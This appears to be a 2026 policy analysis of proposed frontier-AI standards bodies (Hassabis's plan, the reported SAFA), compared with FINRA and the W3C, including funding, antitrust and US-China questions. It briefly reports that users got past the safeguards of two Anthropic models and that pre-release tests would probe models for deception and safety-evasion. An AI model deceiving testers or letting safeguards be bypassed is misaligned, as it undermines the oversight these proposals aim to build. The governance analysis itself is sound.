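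The case partly supports the reply. Aviation did not have to stop until the science was finished, and the inquiry led to much better fatigue testing. But the early rules and the successful test did not prevent the crashes, and may have made people too confident. The industry learned because the navy recovered wreckage from the sea, the authorities grounded the fleet, and the results from testing one Comet in a tank applied to all the others. AI has some equivalent of this, since Anthropic and AISI reconstructed the July incident from its transcripts and are sharing them with METR. That favours starting with standards for records, incident reports and outside access. The comparison is much less comforting for release thresholds, because it took two crashes and 56 deaths to correct the Comet's tests, and the first accident could be far larger if a model helped somebody start an epidemic.

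## The standards bodies proposed for frontier AI in 2026

The bodies that AI executives and American officials proposed in 2026 resemble FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms, more than the W3C. FINRA can fine a member or put it out of business because federal law requires brokerage firms to join. No such law exists for AI companies.

The idea of a dedicated body is a few years older. In August 2022, Cullen O'Keefe, Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety* (TAI stands for transformative AI). They worried that governments would want to put good safety practices into law before anyone had written them down. They suggested, among other things, investigating what an ideal standards body for AI safety would look like.

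### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a much more concrete plan on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on the United States to set up a standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by the industry. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he added that independent members should have a majority and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year.

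The body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer had released the weights. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

The developer would then share the model with the body up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for signs of deception and for attempts to get around safety restrictions. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with anything that affected national security. If someone found a critical weakness after release, the developer would work with the body to fix it.

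The body would revise its tests about every quarter. It would first write them in consultation with the developers, but later write them on its own and keep them secret.

All of this would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", developers could release a frontier model in the US market only if it had passed them.

Hassabis does not explain who would decide that the tests were good enough, or what law would make them compulsory. Compulsory testing would require the tester to decide what counts as a pass, not just report what it found as a voluntary tester can, and release thresholds are the least ready part of AI testing. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would still be keeping to the plan.

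Hassabis told Axios that he expects companies to want the frontier label for its prestige. That seems plausible while the label brings few obligations. Once a frontier model has to pass a test to reach American customers, a company whose model scores just below the threshold for the label will be content to stay there.

The most ambitious part of Hassabis's plan, covered in half a sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier companies if the situation became serious enough. This would be the most expensive kind of conduct standard for companies to follow. Hassabis does not specify who could order a slowdown or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

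He also hopes that the American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. It could have some influence abroad even without a treaty. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) compares it to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions many other countries rely on when they approve medicines. A foreign company that wanted American customers would have to pass the American test. But the test would not apply to a government that built a dangerous model for its own military, because that government would not need American customers.

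### Support from rivals and the White House draft

Several of Hassabis's competitors welcomed the plan within a week. Kahn lists endorsements from Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Dorsey of Block. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion, though neither comment commits them to much. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology companies, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. According to Axios, he had proposed a government agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block unsafe models.

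The companies had a practical reason to want a regulator with settled rules, which might spare them sudden orders from the government. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that let developers give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that sharing was voluntary and that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier. Later that month the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that users had broken through the models' safeguards. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted.

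The White House was already working on a similar idea. Unnamed people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking, would help the AI companies set the standards. Their involvement could have been useful, because banks would suffer some of the harm from a lax standard. But it was unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

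On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations still thought that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a regulator. Two people who had seen a draft executive order told The Information that the administration had written it to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers (*Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). By 28 August, Hess (2026) was reporting in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had stopped.

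The reported reasons also come from unnamed sources. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reporting that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese summary of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李 (Li Jia)), blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly called Trump about the proposed regulator, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). Both explanations could be true, since a divided administration is easier to lobby. In mid-September senior officials were still meeting almost daily to discuss possible guardrails, as Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported, while Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

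### The plan for SAFA

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites unnamed sources who said the talks had begun before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

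Only the existence of the talks is on the record. The other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, and from articles that relayed it. The unnamed people said the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and expected it to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. The three companies had wanted the government involved, but Li reports that after the executive order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it did any more.

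SAFA's main tasks would reportedly be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into practical standards, and set qualifications for independent auditors. These are sensible, and most are feasible with existing testing methods. Standardizing the earlier promises could be the most valuable task if it replaced each company's own wording and exceptions with a common text.

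The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the government's testing centre, already does some of this, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do enough. They had some grounds for concern, because CAISI's director, Kahn notes, had resigned in July after about three months in the job. The group had also not settled how companies would join SAFA, and none of the reports explains how SAFA would enforce its standards.

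Its leadership was also undecided. Li lists possible leaders such as Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but adds that the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who had left his job as a White House AI adviser only in June, about becoming chief executive.

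Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though they could come under SAFA's standards later if their models reached its thresholds. SAFA would choose those thresholds, so three companies could decide when their rivals' models need testing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. However, Meta and Cohere can ignore SAFA as long as it is purely private.

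The White House then changed course and, on 29 September, unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president emphasised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An unnamed source told Gold (2026), for *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, that Zuckerberg had begun thinking about what became the accord at a state dinner the week before. If the reports are right, Zuckerberg helped stop the proposed regulator and then helped shape the voluntary agreement.

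### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. Under the Securities Exchange Act, nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the American public must belong to a registered association of brokers, and FINRA is the only general one. A firm that leaves must therefore give up most of its business. Individual brokers also have to register with FINRA and pass its exams.

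FINRA writes rules on matters such as how brokers treat customers and what records firms keep. It generally has to submit a new rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether it is consistent with the Act. The SEC has 45 days to decide but can extend this to as many as 240. It can also change or delete FINRA's existing rules.

Suppose a firm's brokers persuade retired customers to buy risky investments that pay the brokers high commissions. FINRA's examiners, who visit each firm at least once every four years and more often where they see greater risk, notice the pattern and demand the brokers' e-mails. FINRA cannot issue a subpoena, but it can bar a broker who refuses to cooperate from working for any member firm. If the case does not settle, it goes to a panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people with industry experience. The panel can fine, suspend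 or expel the firm. The firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the case. The judges thought the Constitution probably does not let a private organisation put a company out of business without government review. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market would probably need a government agency to review its decisions too.

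FINRA's rulemaking would also be too slow for AI tests that change every quarter. If the SEC took its full 240 days to review a set of tests, two newer sets would be due before it had approved the first. The law lets certain FINRA rules, such as those on fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and gives the SEC 60 days to suspend them. AI tests could follow the same procedure, and only more general requirements would need full review.

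### The W3C, FINRA and SAFA compared

| | W3C | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins** | Any organisation that chooses to | Nearly all US brokerage firms, by law | Planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; membership rules undecided |
| **Who pays** | Mostly members, through dues | Mostly members, through fees | Not reported; Hassabis suggested mostly industry |
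| **What it writes** | Voluntary technical standards | Binding rules for firms and brokers | Standards for testing, incident reports, safety promises and auditors |
| **Who checks** | Anyone, with public tests | FINRA's examiners | Outside testers and auditors; perhaps SAFA itself |
| **What happens to a violator** | Nothing, unless a law or contract requires the standard | Fine, suspension or expulsion | Not reported |
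| **Who can overrule it** | Members, on appeal; browser makers in practice, by ignoring it | The SEC and federal courts | No government agency |

SAFA would deal mainly with conduct, as FINRA does, but like the W3C it could not make anyone join or stay.

A private body could copy more of FINRA than the table suggests. Companies can agree by contract to let inspectors in, hand over records and pay fines, and much of FINRA's daily work rests on rules its members agree to follow. But a brokerage firm accepts a heavy fine because it would lose its business if it left FINRA. If SAFA fined Google a billion dollars, Google could resign and keep selling Gemini.

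Contracts can discourage companies from leaving. The W3C's patent policy does this in a small way, because a company that withdraws from a working group remains bound by some of its promises. SAFA's members could go further and each deposit a large sum that they would lose if independent judges found a serious violation. These deposits would also give customers better evidence of commitment than a signature. But they would not bind a company that never joined, and no report suggests that SAFA's founders are considering the idea.

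A private body would also lack FINRA's legal protection. American courts generally do not let firms sue FINRA for damages over its regulatory decisions, because it is carrying out duties under the Securities Exchange Act. A developer whose model SAFA publicly called dangerous could try to sue for lost sales, and the threat of a lawsuit might make testers cautious about what they publish. SAFA could ask members to give up the right to sue when they join, but it could not ask this of companies outside it.

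The public would also lose protection. The SEC can reject a FINRA rule that favours firms over their customers, or remove FINRA officials who fail to do their job. If SAFA's members agreed on a weak test, no agency could reject it.

The SEC could not take on this role under its present powers. The Act covers associations of securities brokers, and a company that sells access to a chatbot is not a broker. If OpenAI or Anthropic listed their shares, they would have to disclose more to the SEC, but they would not have to join a safety body. Congress would therefore need to pass a new law. It could choose another agency, although Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees a similar body for futures traders, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees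 one for the electricity grid.

### Whether to begin with voluntary submission

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now leads the safety research organisation LawZero, objected to making Hassabis's plan voluntary at first. According to Kahn, he understood the pragmatic argument but insisted on "a clear and precise roadmap" from a voluntary system to a mandatory one. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

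The pragmatic argument for a voluntary body is partly political. As Kahn points out, the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected AI licensing, so a voluntary, company-funded body may be the only kind it would accept. Such a body could also start without waiting for Congress. The technical argument is that a bad test does less damage while companies can still release a model that fails it.

The companies that most need testing can decline to join a voluntary body. The body also depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, so it may hesitate to publish a result that would make one leave. Even a company that joins in good faith may withdraw when a test threatens to delay an important release.

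The electricity grid is both an encouraging and a worrying precedent. American utilities formed what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a large blackout, and its standards were initially voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that the Ohio utility where it began had violated several of NERC's standards, and they recommended making the standards compulsory. Congress passed a law to do so in 2005. Two years later the federal energy regulator approved 83 standards at once. It could act that quickly because NERC had been writing and revising such standards for decades.

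NERC's voluntary period was useful preparation, but it lasted almost 40 years, and it took a disaster to end it. NERC's leaders had been asking Congress for compulsory standards since the late 1990s. This supports Bengio's demand for a definite plan from the start. Congress could, for example, set a date after which developers must submit their frontier models for testing, and decide later whether the models must also pass. That would give the testers time to improve their methods without letting the companies decide how long the voluntary period lasts.

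Bengio's objection is even more serious for SAFA than for the Hassabis plan he was criticising. Hassabis intended the tests to become compulsory under federal oversight, but the reported plan for SAFA leaves out the government, the only institution that could require companies to take part.

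## Industry funding, independence and competition law

When rival companies write their own safety rules, they may make the rules too weak, because they have to follow them. They may also write rules that they can easily meet but other competitors cannot. A body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could, for example, choose a biology test that all their models already pass, or require a security team that a start-up cannot afford.

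### Who pays the tester

In their July 2026 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy treat weak rules largely as a problem of money. They compare Hassabis's plan for industry funding to how credit-rating agencies worked before the 2008 financial crisis.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted to sell bonds backed by home loans paid an agency such as Moody's to rate how safe they were. If one agency was strict, the bank could go to another. The US government's inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006.

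The comparison fits a voluntary AI body better than a compulsory one like FINRA, because a company could stop paying SAFA after a bad test result.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider five questions unresolved, including independence, access and national security. Companies now let outsiders test their models one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can refuse. Most of the people who could do the testing well work in the industry. A body that could examine every leading model before release would also attract spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish, which are problems FINRA has never had to deal with.

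They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American, industry-funded body as an international authority, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Their fifth question is about the science of measurement, which is unsettled.

The main proposed remedy is to divide the work among separate organisations with separate budgets. The organisation that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies. The industry could pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs common benchmarks for AI systems. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would conduct the evaluations. Google, for example, might pay for software for testing whether a model will help design a virus, but it would have no say in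 how often the model can help before it fails the test.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also tie each company's funding to access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that the company could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. They want conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that testing models does not become a stepping stone to a job at an AI company.

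The proposal's weak point is that it does not identify who would provide the neutral money. Governments are an obvious source, but they have interests of their own. According to Kahn, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. Charitable money may not be neutral either. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety research, were early investors in Anthropic. Still, taking money from a donor with a stake in one company is probably less of a problem than taking the entire budget from the companies being tested.

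### FINRA's record

FINRA has compulsory membership, SEC supervision, and a board on which public governors must outnumber industry representatives, but critics still think it is too lenient.

Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Whistleblowers have accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

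The most specific evidence comes from SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA did not label any firm "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so. The label warns investors that a firm is high-risk and can force the firm to set money aside. Using public information about customer complaints, regulatory trouble and links to brokers from expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

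SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has a reason to find fault. The 13 firms are also less than half a percent of FINRA's membership. FINRA's rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by letting brokers go, so the threat may have changed some firms' behaviour before FINRA had to act. That would partly answer the criticism, but investors still get no warning about firms that FINRA doesn't label.

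FINRA is not always lenient. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, roughly 7% of the company's revenue in the previous year. Its record is better described as uneven than as a sham, but FINRA has far stronger powers than SAFA would have.

A public majority on the board may not be enough to fix this. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention worries about "composition drift", in which public members' changing conflicts of interest move the board away from public priorities. On an AI board, a professor might count as a public member while relying on an AI company for research funding or computing time.

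### Members' fees at the W3C

A strict ban on industry money would rule out the W3C, which gets most of its funding from members' dues. This funding does little harm to its interoperability standards, because browser makers want those standards to work.

The W3C also has so many members that no single company can threaten its budget. For many years its largest American members each paid $77,000 a year, less than Google pays one experienced engineer. If three AI companies split SAFA's costs equally and one left after a poor test result, SAFA would lose a third of its income. Banks, insurers and large customers could reduce this dependence by paying a share of the costs, and they would have more reason than the developers to want strict tests.

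The browser makers took over HTML by writing the browser code, not by withholding their W3C dues. AI companies would have similar power over a standards body because its testers would need their models, so guaranteed access to those models may matter even more than the source of the body's funding.

### How competition law treats standards bodies

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, is meant to prevent rivals from using agreements to hurt customers or competitors. The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. A successful plaintiff normally collects three times its losses.

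A technical standard is an agreement between rivals, but usually a useful one, so courts generally judge it under the rule of reason. Two Supreme Court cases involving safety codes show how a standards body can run into antitrust problems.

*ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. A small rival, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a time delay and had won an important customer. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the chairman worked on a letter asking ASME whether a delay was acceptable, and the chairman drafted ASME's unfavourable reply. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device broke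 the code.

The court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although the organisation had not approved the scheme or gained from it. ASME had let volunteers speak in its name, and the court wanted it to have a reason to stop them from abusing this power. An AI body could face similar liability if an OpenAI employee on one of its committees wrote an official opinion that a start-up's safeguards failed the standard.

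*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) was about packing a vote. The National Fire Protection Association wrote an electrical code that many state and local governments adopted as law. Indian Head made plastic pipe for electrical wiring and proposed that the code allow it. Steel-pipe makers, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had technically followed the association's rules.

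Allied Tube argued that it had only tried to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The court rejected this defence seven to two, because the association was a private body and many of its members had a financial interest in the result. Google can therefore lobby Congress for a rule that hurts open models, but it would take a serious legal risk if it packed a SAFA vote to get the same rule.

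### The 2004 statute

Congress reduced the antitrust risk for standards bodies with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must use the rule of reason to judge a qualifying body's standards work, including its use of standards in conformity assessment. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission of this work, a plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not the usual triple damages.

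To qualify, a body must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. SAFA might not qualify if its three founders kept control of it.

The Act also protects only the organisation and expressly excludes the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still owe triple damages even if SAFA did not. An older law gives companies similar protection for joint research projects registered with the government. It could cover developing a safety test together, but not agreements about how the companies market their products.

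### Test methods and release dates

Suppose three companies agree to ask their models the same 1,000 questions about biological weapons and publish the results in the same format. A court would probably treat this as ordinary standards work, because each company still decides when to release its model and customers can compare the models more easily. If the companies instead agree that none of them will release a new model before March, they are restricting supply, as oil producers do when they agree to pump less.

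Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be an acceptable defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not let an industry decide that competition itself is too dangerous.

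An agreement not to release any model that fails a test is harder to classify, and a strong safety standard would need that kind of agreement. Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. Companies have a better defence if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses, than if they sign an agreement with one another. But the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

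A law requiring developers to stop at a certain threshold would avoid most of this problem, because a company that stops to comply with the law is not conspiring with its rivals.

Courts and officials have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree on timetables, even for safety measures. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and of agreeing on when to install them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could similarly agree that none of them would adopt an expensive safeguard before the others, and describe this as responsible coordination.

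### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wanted the US government to mediate talks between companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would if they were competing, which gives subscribers less for their money. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking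 the government for regulation or an exemption.

The lawsuit looks weak based on what is public so far. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and four executives can praise the same idea without agreeing to carry it out. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the pressure on each company not to slow down by itself, but the statement asked the government to act. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because the companies have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over private messages.

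Altman replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on common safety requirements. Both men may be right, because existing law probably lets their companies write a test together but may not let them agree on a slowdown. The antitrust lawyer Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

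The waiver got a hostile reception in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted "barriers to entry" to protect themselves from challengers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

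### An exemption or official guidance

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already proposed an exemption in July 2026, in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, loss of control and theft by foreign adversaries. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's training or release if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety reasons.

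The bill sensibly treats sharing information and delaying a model as different things, but its safeguards for delays are weak. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval, and the notice would stay secret. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) emphasises Chinese espionage and says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing and boycotts, but that prohibition applies only to the part on sharing information. A court might well refuse to protect a boycott disguised as a safety delay, but clearer wording in the bill could easily remove the doubt.

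*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to agree on a slower rollout. Most of the experts in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standards body could address the safety concerns under existing law. A third preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was open to an exemption. The answers are anonymous and the Chamber gives no count, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

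The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration. The agencies asked for views on new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz replied that the agencies should remain highly suspicious of rivals that share plans for future output and innovation (a16z (2026)). A schedule of upcoming model releases would be such a plan.

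Companies can also request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. In April 2020 the Department cleared several medical suppliers to cooperate on distributing protective equipment, using an expedited procedure under which it had promised to answer within seven days.

However, guidance and review letters do not stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing, and private subscribers brought the September case. A waiver from an agency could not fully protect Amodei either. Congress could, but the experts trusted it least to write a good exemption. Guidance is probably enough for a standards body that only develops tests and reporting rules, but companies that want to agree on a slowdown would need a law.

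### The barrier to entry

Developers of open models have particular reason to fear exclusion. Li reports concerns that SAFA could create a new barrier to the market and make it hard for these developers to take part in writing standards. Part of the problem is that compliance costs can weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% at a start-up with $20 million.

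Some requirements could also be impossible for an open model to meet, however much money its developer has. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer cannot monitor how they use it or withdraw it when someone finds a flaw. A standard that required either would exclude open models without mentioning them. There may be a safety reason for such a rule, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. But if the companies that sell closed models wrote the rule, outsiders would struggle to tell whether safety was the real motive.

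Supporters of standards reply that the rules can exempt smaller developers. Hassabis's plan exempts those with weaker models, and California's SB 53 largely exempts those with lower revenue. A slowdown that applied only to the leading developers would also help their competitors catch up.

This answers the complaint about cost well, but the exemptions can create gaps. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A small company can therefore build a model that needs testing. If the body instead exempts models below a fixed level of ability, small developers will lose the exemption as their models improve. If that level rises with the best models, a model that could help someone make a weapon might escape testing because better ones exist.

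The body could test every model above a fixed level of danger and use the large companies' fees to pay for small developers' tests. It could also specify what a safeguard must achieve and let developers choose the method, which would give open models a fair chance to qualify. Neither measure would burden the leading companies much. If they refused both, Ferguson's suspicion about their motives would be much harder to dismiss.

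## Whether the United States, China and others would join one body

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest AI models, so an international standards body would lack a large share of the leading developers if either country did not join. The W3C has members from both, but it never had to persuade either government to join.

### Members without governments

The W3C became international by adding hosts in France, Japan and China to the first one at MIT. Each host dealt with the members in its region, so a Chinese company could arrange its membership through a Chinese university and still have the same vote as Microsoft.

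Countries are not members of the W3C, but their agencies can join. China keeps Taiwan out of the ITU and other United Nations agencies, but Taiwan's digital ministry has belonged to the W3C alongside the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. The W3C's members could work on page layout without first settling who represents Taiwan.

Chinese companies have also brought their own ideas to the W3C. In 2021, at the urging of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and others, it set up a working group on MiniApps, small programs that run inside a larger app such as WeChat. The idea has not spread much outside China, but Chinese members still agreed with the other members about style sheets.

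### WAPI

Wireless networking went less smoothly. In 2003 China published its own security standard for wireless networks, WAPI, and announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use it. China had a good technical reason, because researchers had broken the security of early Wi-Fi in 2001. But the government kept WAPI's encryption method secret and gave it only to selected Chinese companies, so a foreign manufacturer would have had to work with one of them, possibly a competitor.

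Intel said it would stop selling Wi-Fi chips in China when the rule took effect. American officials treated the rule as a trade barrier, and in April 2004 China agreed to postpone it indefinitely.

China then asked ISO and the IEC to adopt WAPI as an international standard. WAPI was competing with 802.11i, a repaired version of Wi-Fi security written by the IEEE, an engineers' association based in the United States. Some Chinese experts could not get American visas for a meeting in Florida, and the Chinese delegation walked out of another meeting in Frankfurt. In March 2006 the national organisations approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI. China accused the IEEE of unfair tactics.

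WAPI survived because of the size of the Chinese market. From about 2009 Chinese regulators allowed phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and Apple sold such an iPhone there in 2010. A phone can support both standards at little cost, so the dispute ended with both in one device. Rival safety standards for AI would be harder to combine. A company could meet the stricter of two limits, but each government might also want to examine the model, and neither would want the other to see the model.

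### Huawei

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so companies needed a licence to give it most American technology. Lawyers disagreed about whether explaining a design at a standards meeting counted as exporting technology to everyone in the room. The IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals, but lifted the ban within days, after Chinese scientists protested. Some American companies kept quiet at meetings that Huawei attended, or stayed away, which gave Huawei more influence over the standards, contrary to Washington's intent.

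In June 2020 the department let companies share certain technology with Huawei to write standards. In September 2022 it extended this permission to cover sharing with other listed companies. Companies therefore waited 13 months for the permission covering Huawei and more than three years for the one covering the rest.

Export controls generally do not apply to published information, which protects a body like the W3C, which works almost entirely in public. A frontier AI body that kept its tests secret would lose much of this protection. The 2020 and 2022 rules might not help either, because they mainly cover less sensitive technology, and a method for getting a model to design a virus is extremely sensitive.

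### OpenAI's two proposals

OpenAI has supported including China in an international AI body. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting from May, describes a body of leading governments, headed by the United States and including China. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses of AI, but no government has set up such a body. The article doesn't mention any power to impose penalties or explain why China would accept its main rival's leadership.

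On 21 September OpenAI published a more detailed plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which pays particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of developing their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists the national AI safety institutes the plan would build on: those of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The list does not include China. CAISI, the American testing centre, would have the central role, along with national industry bodies.

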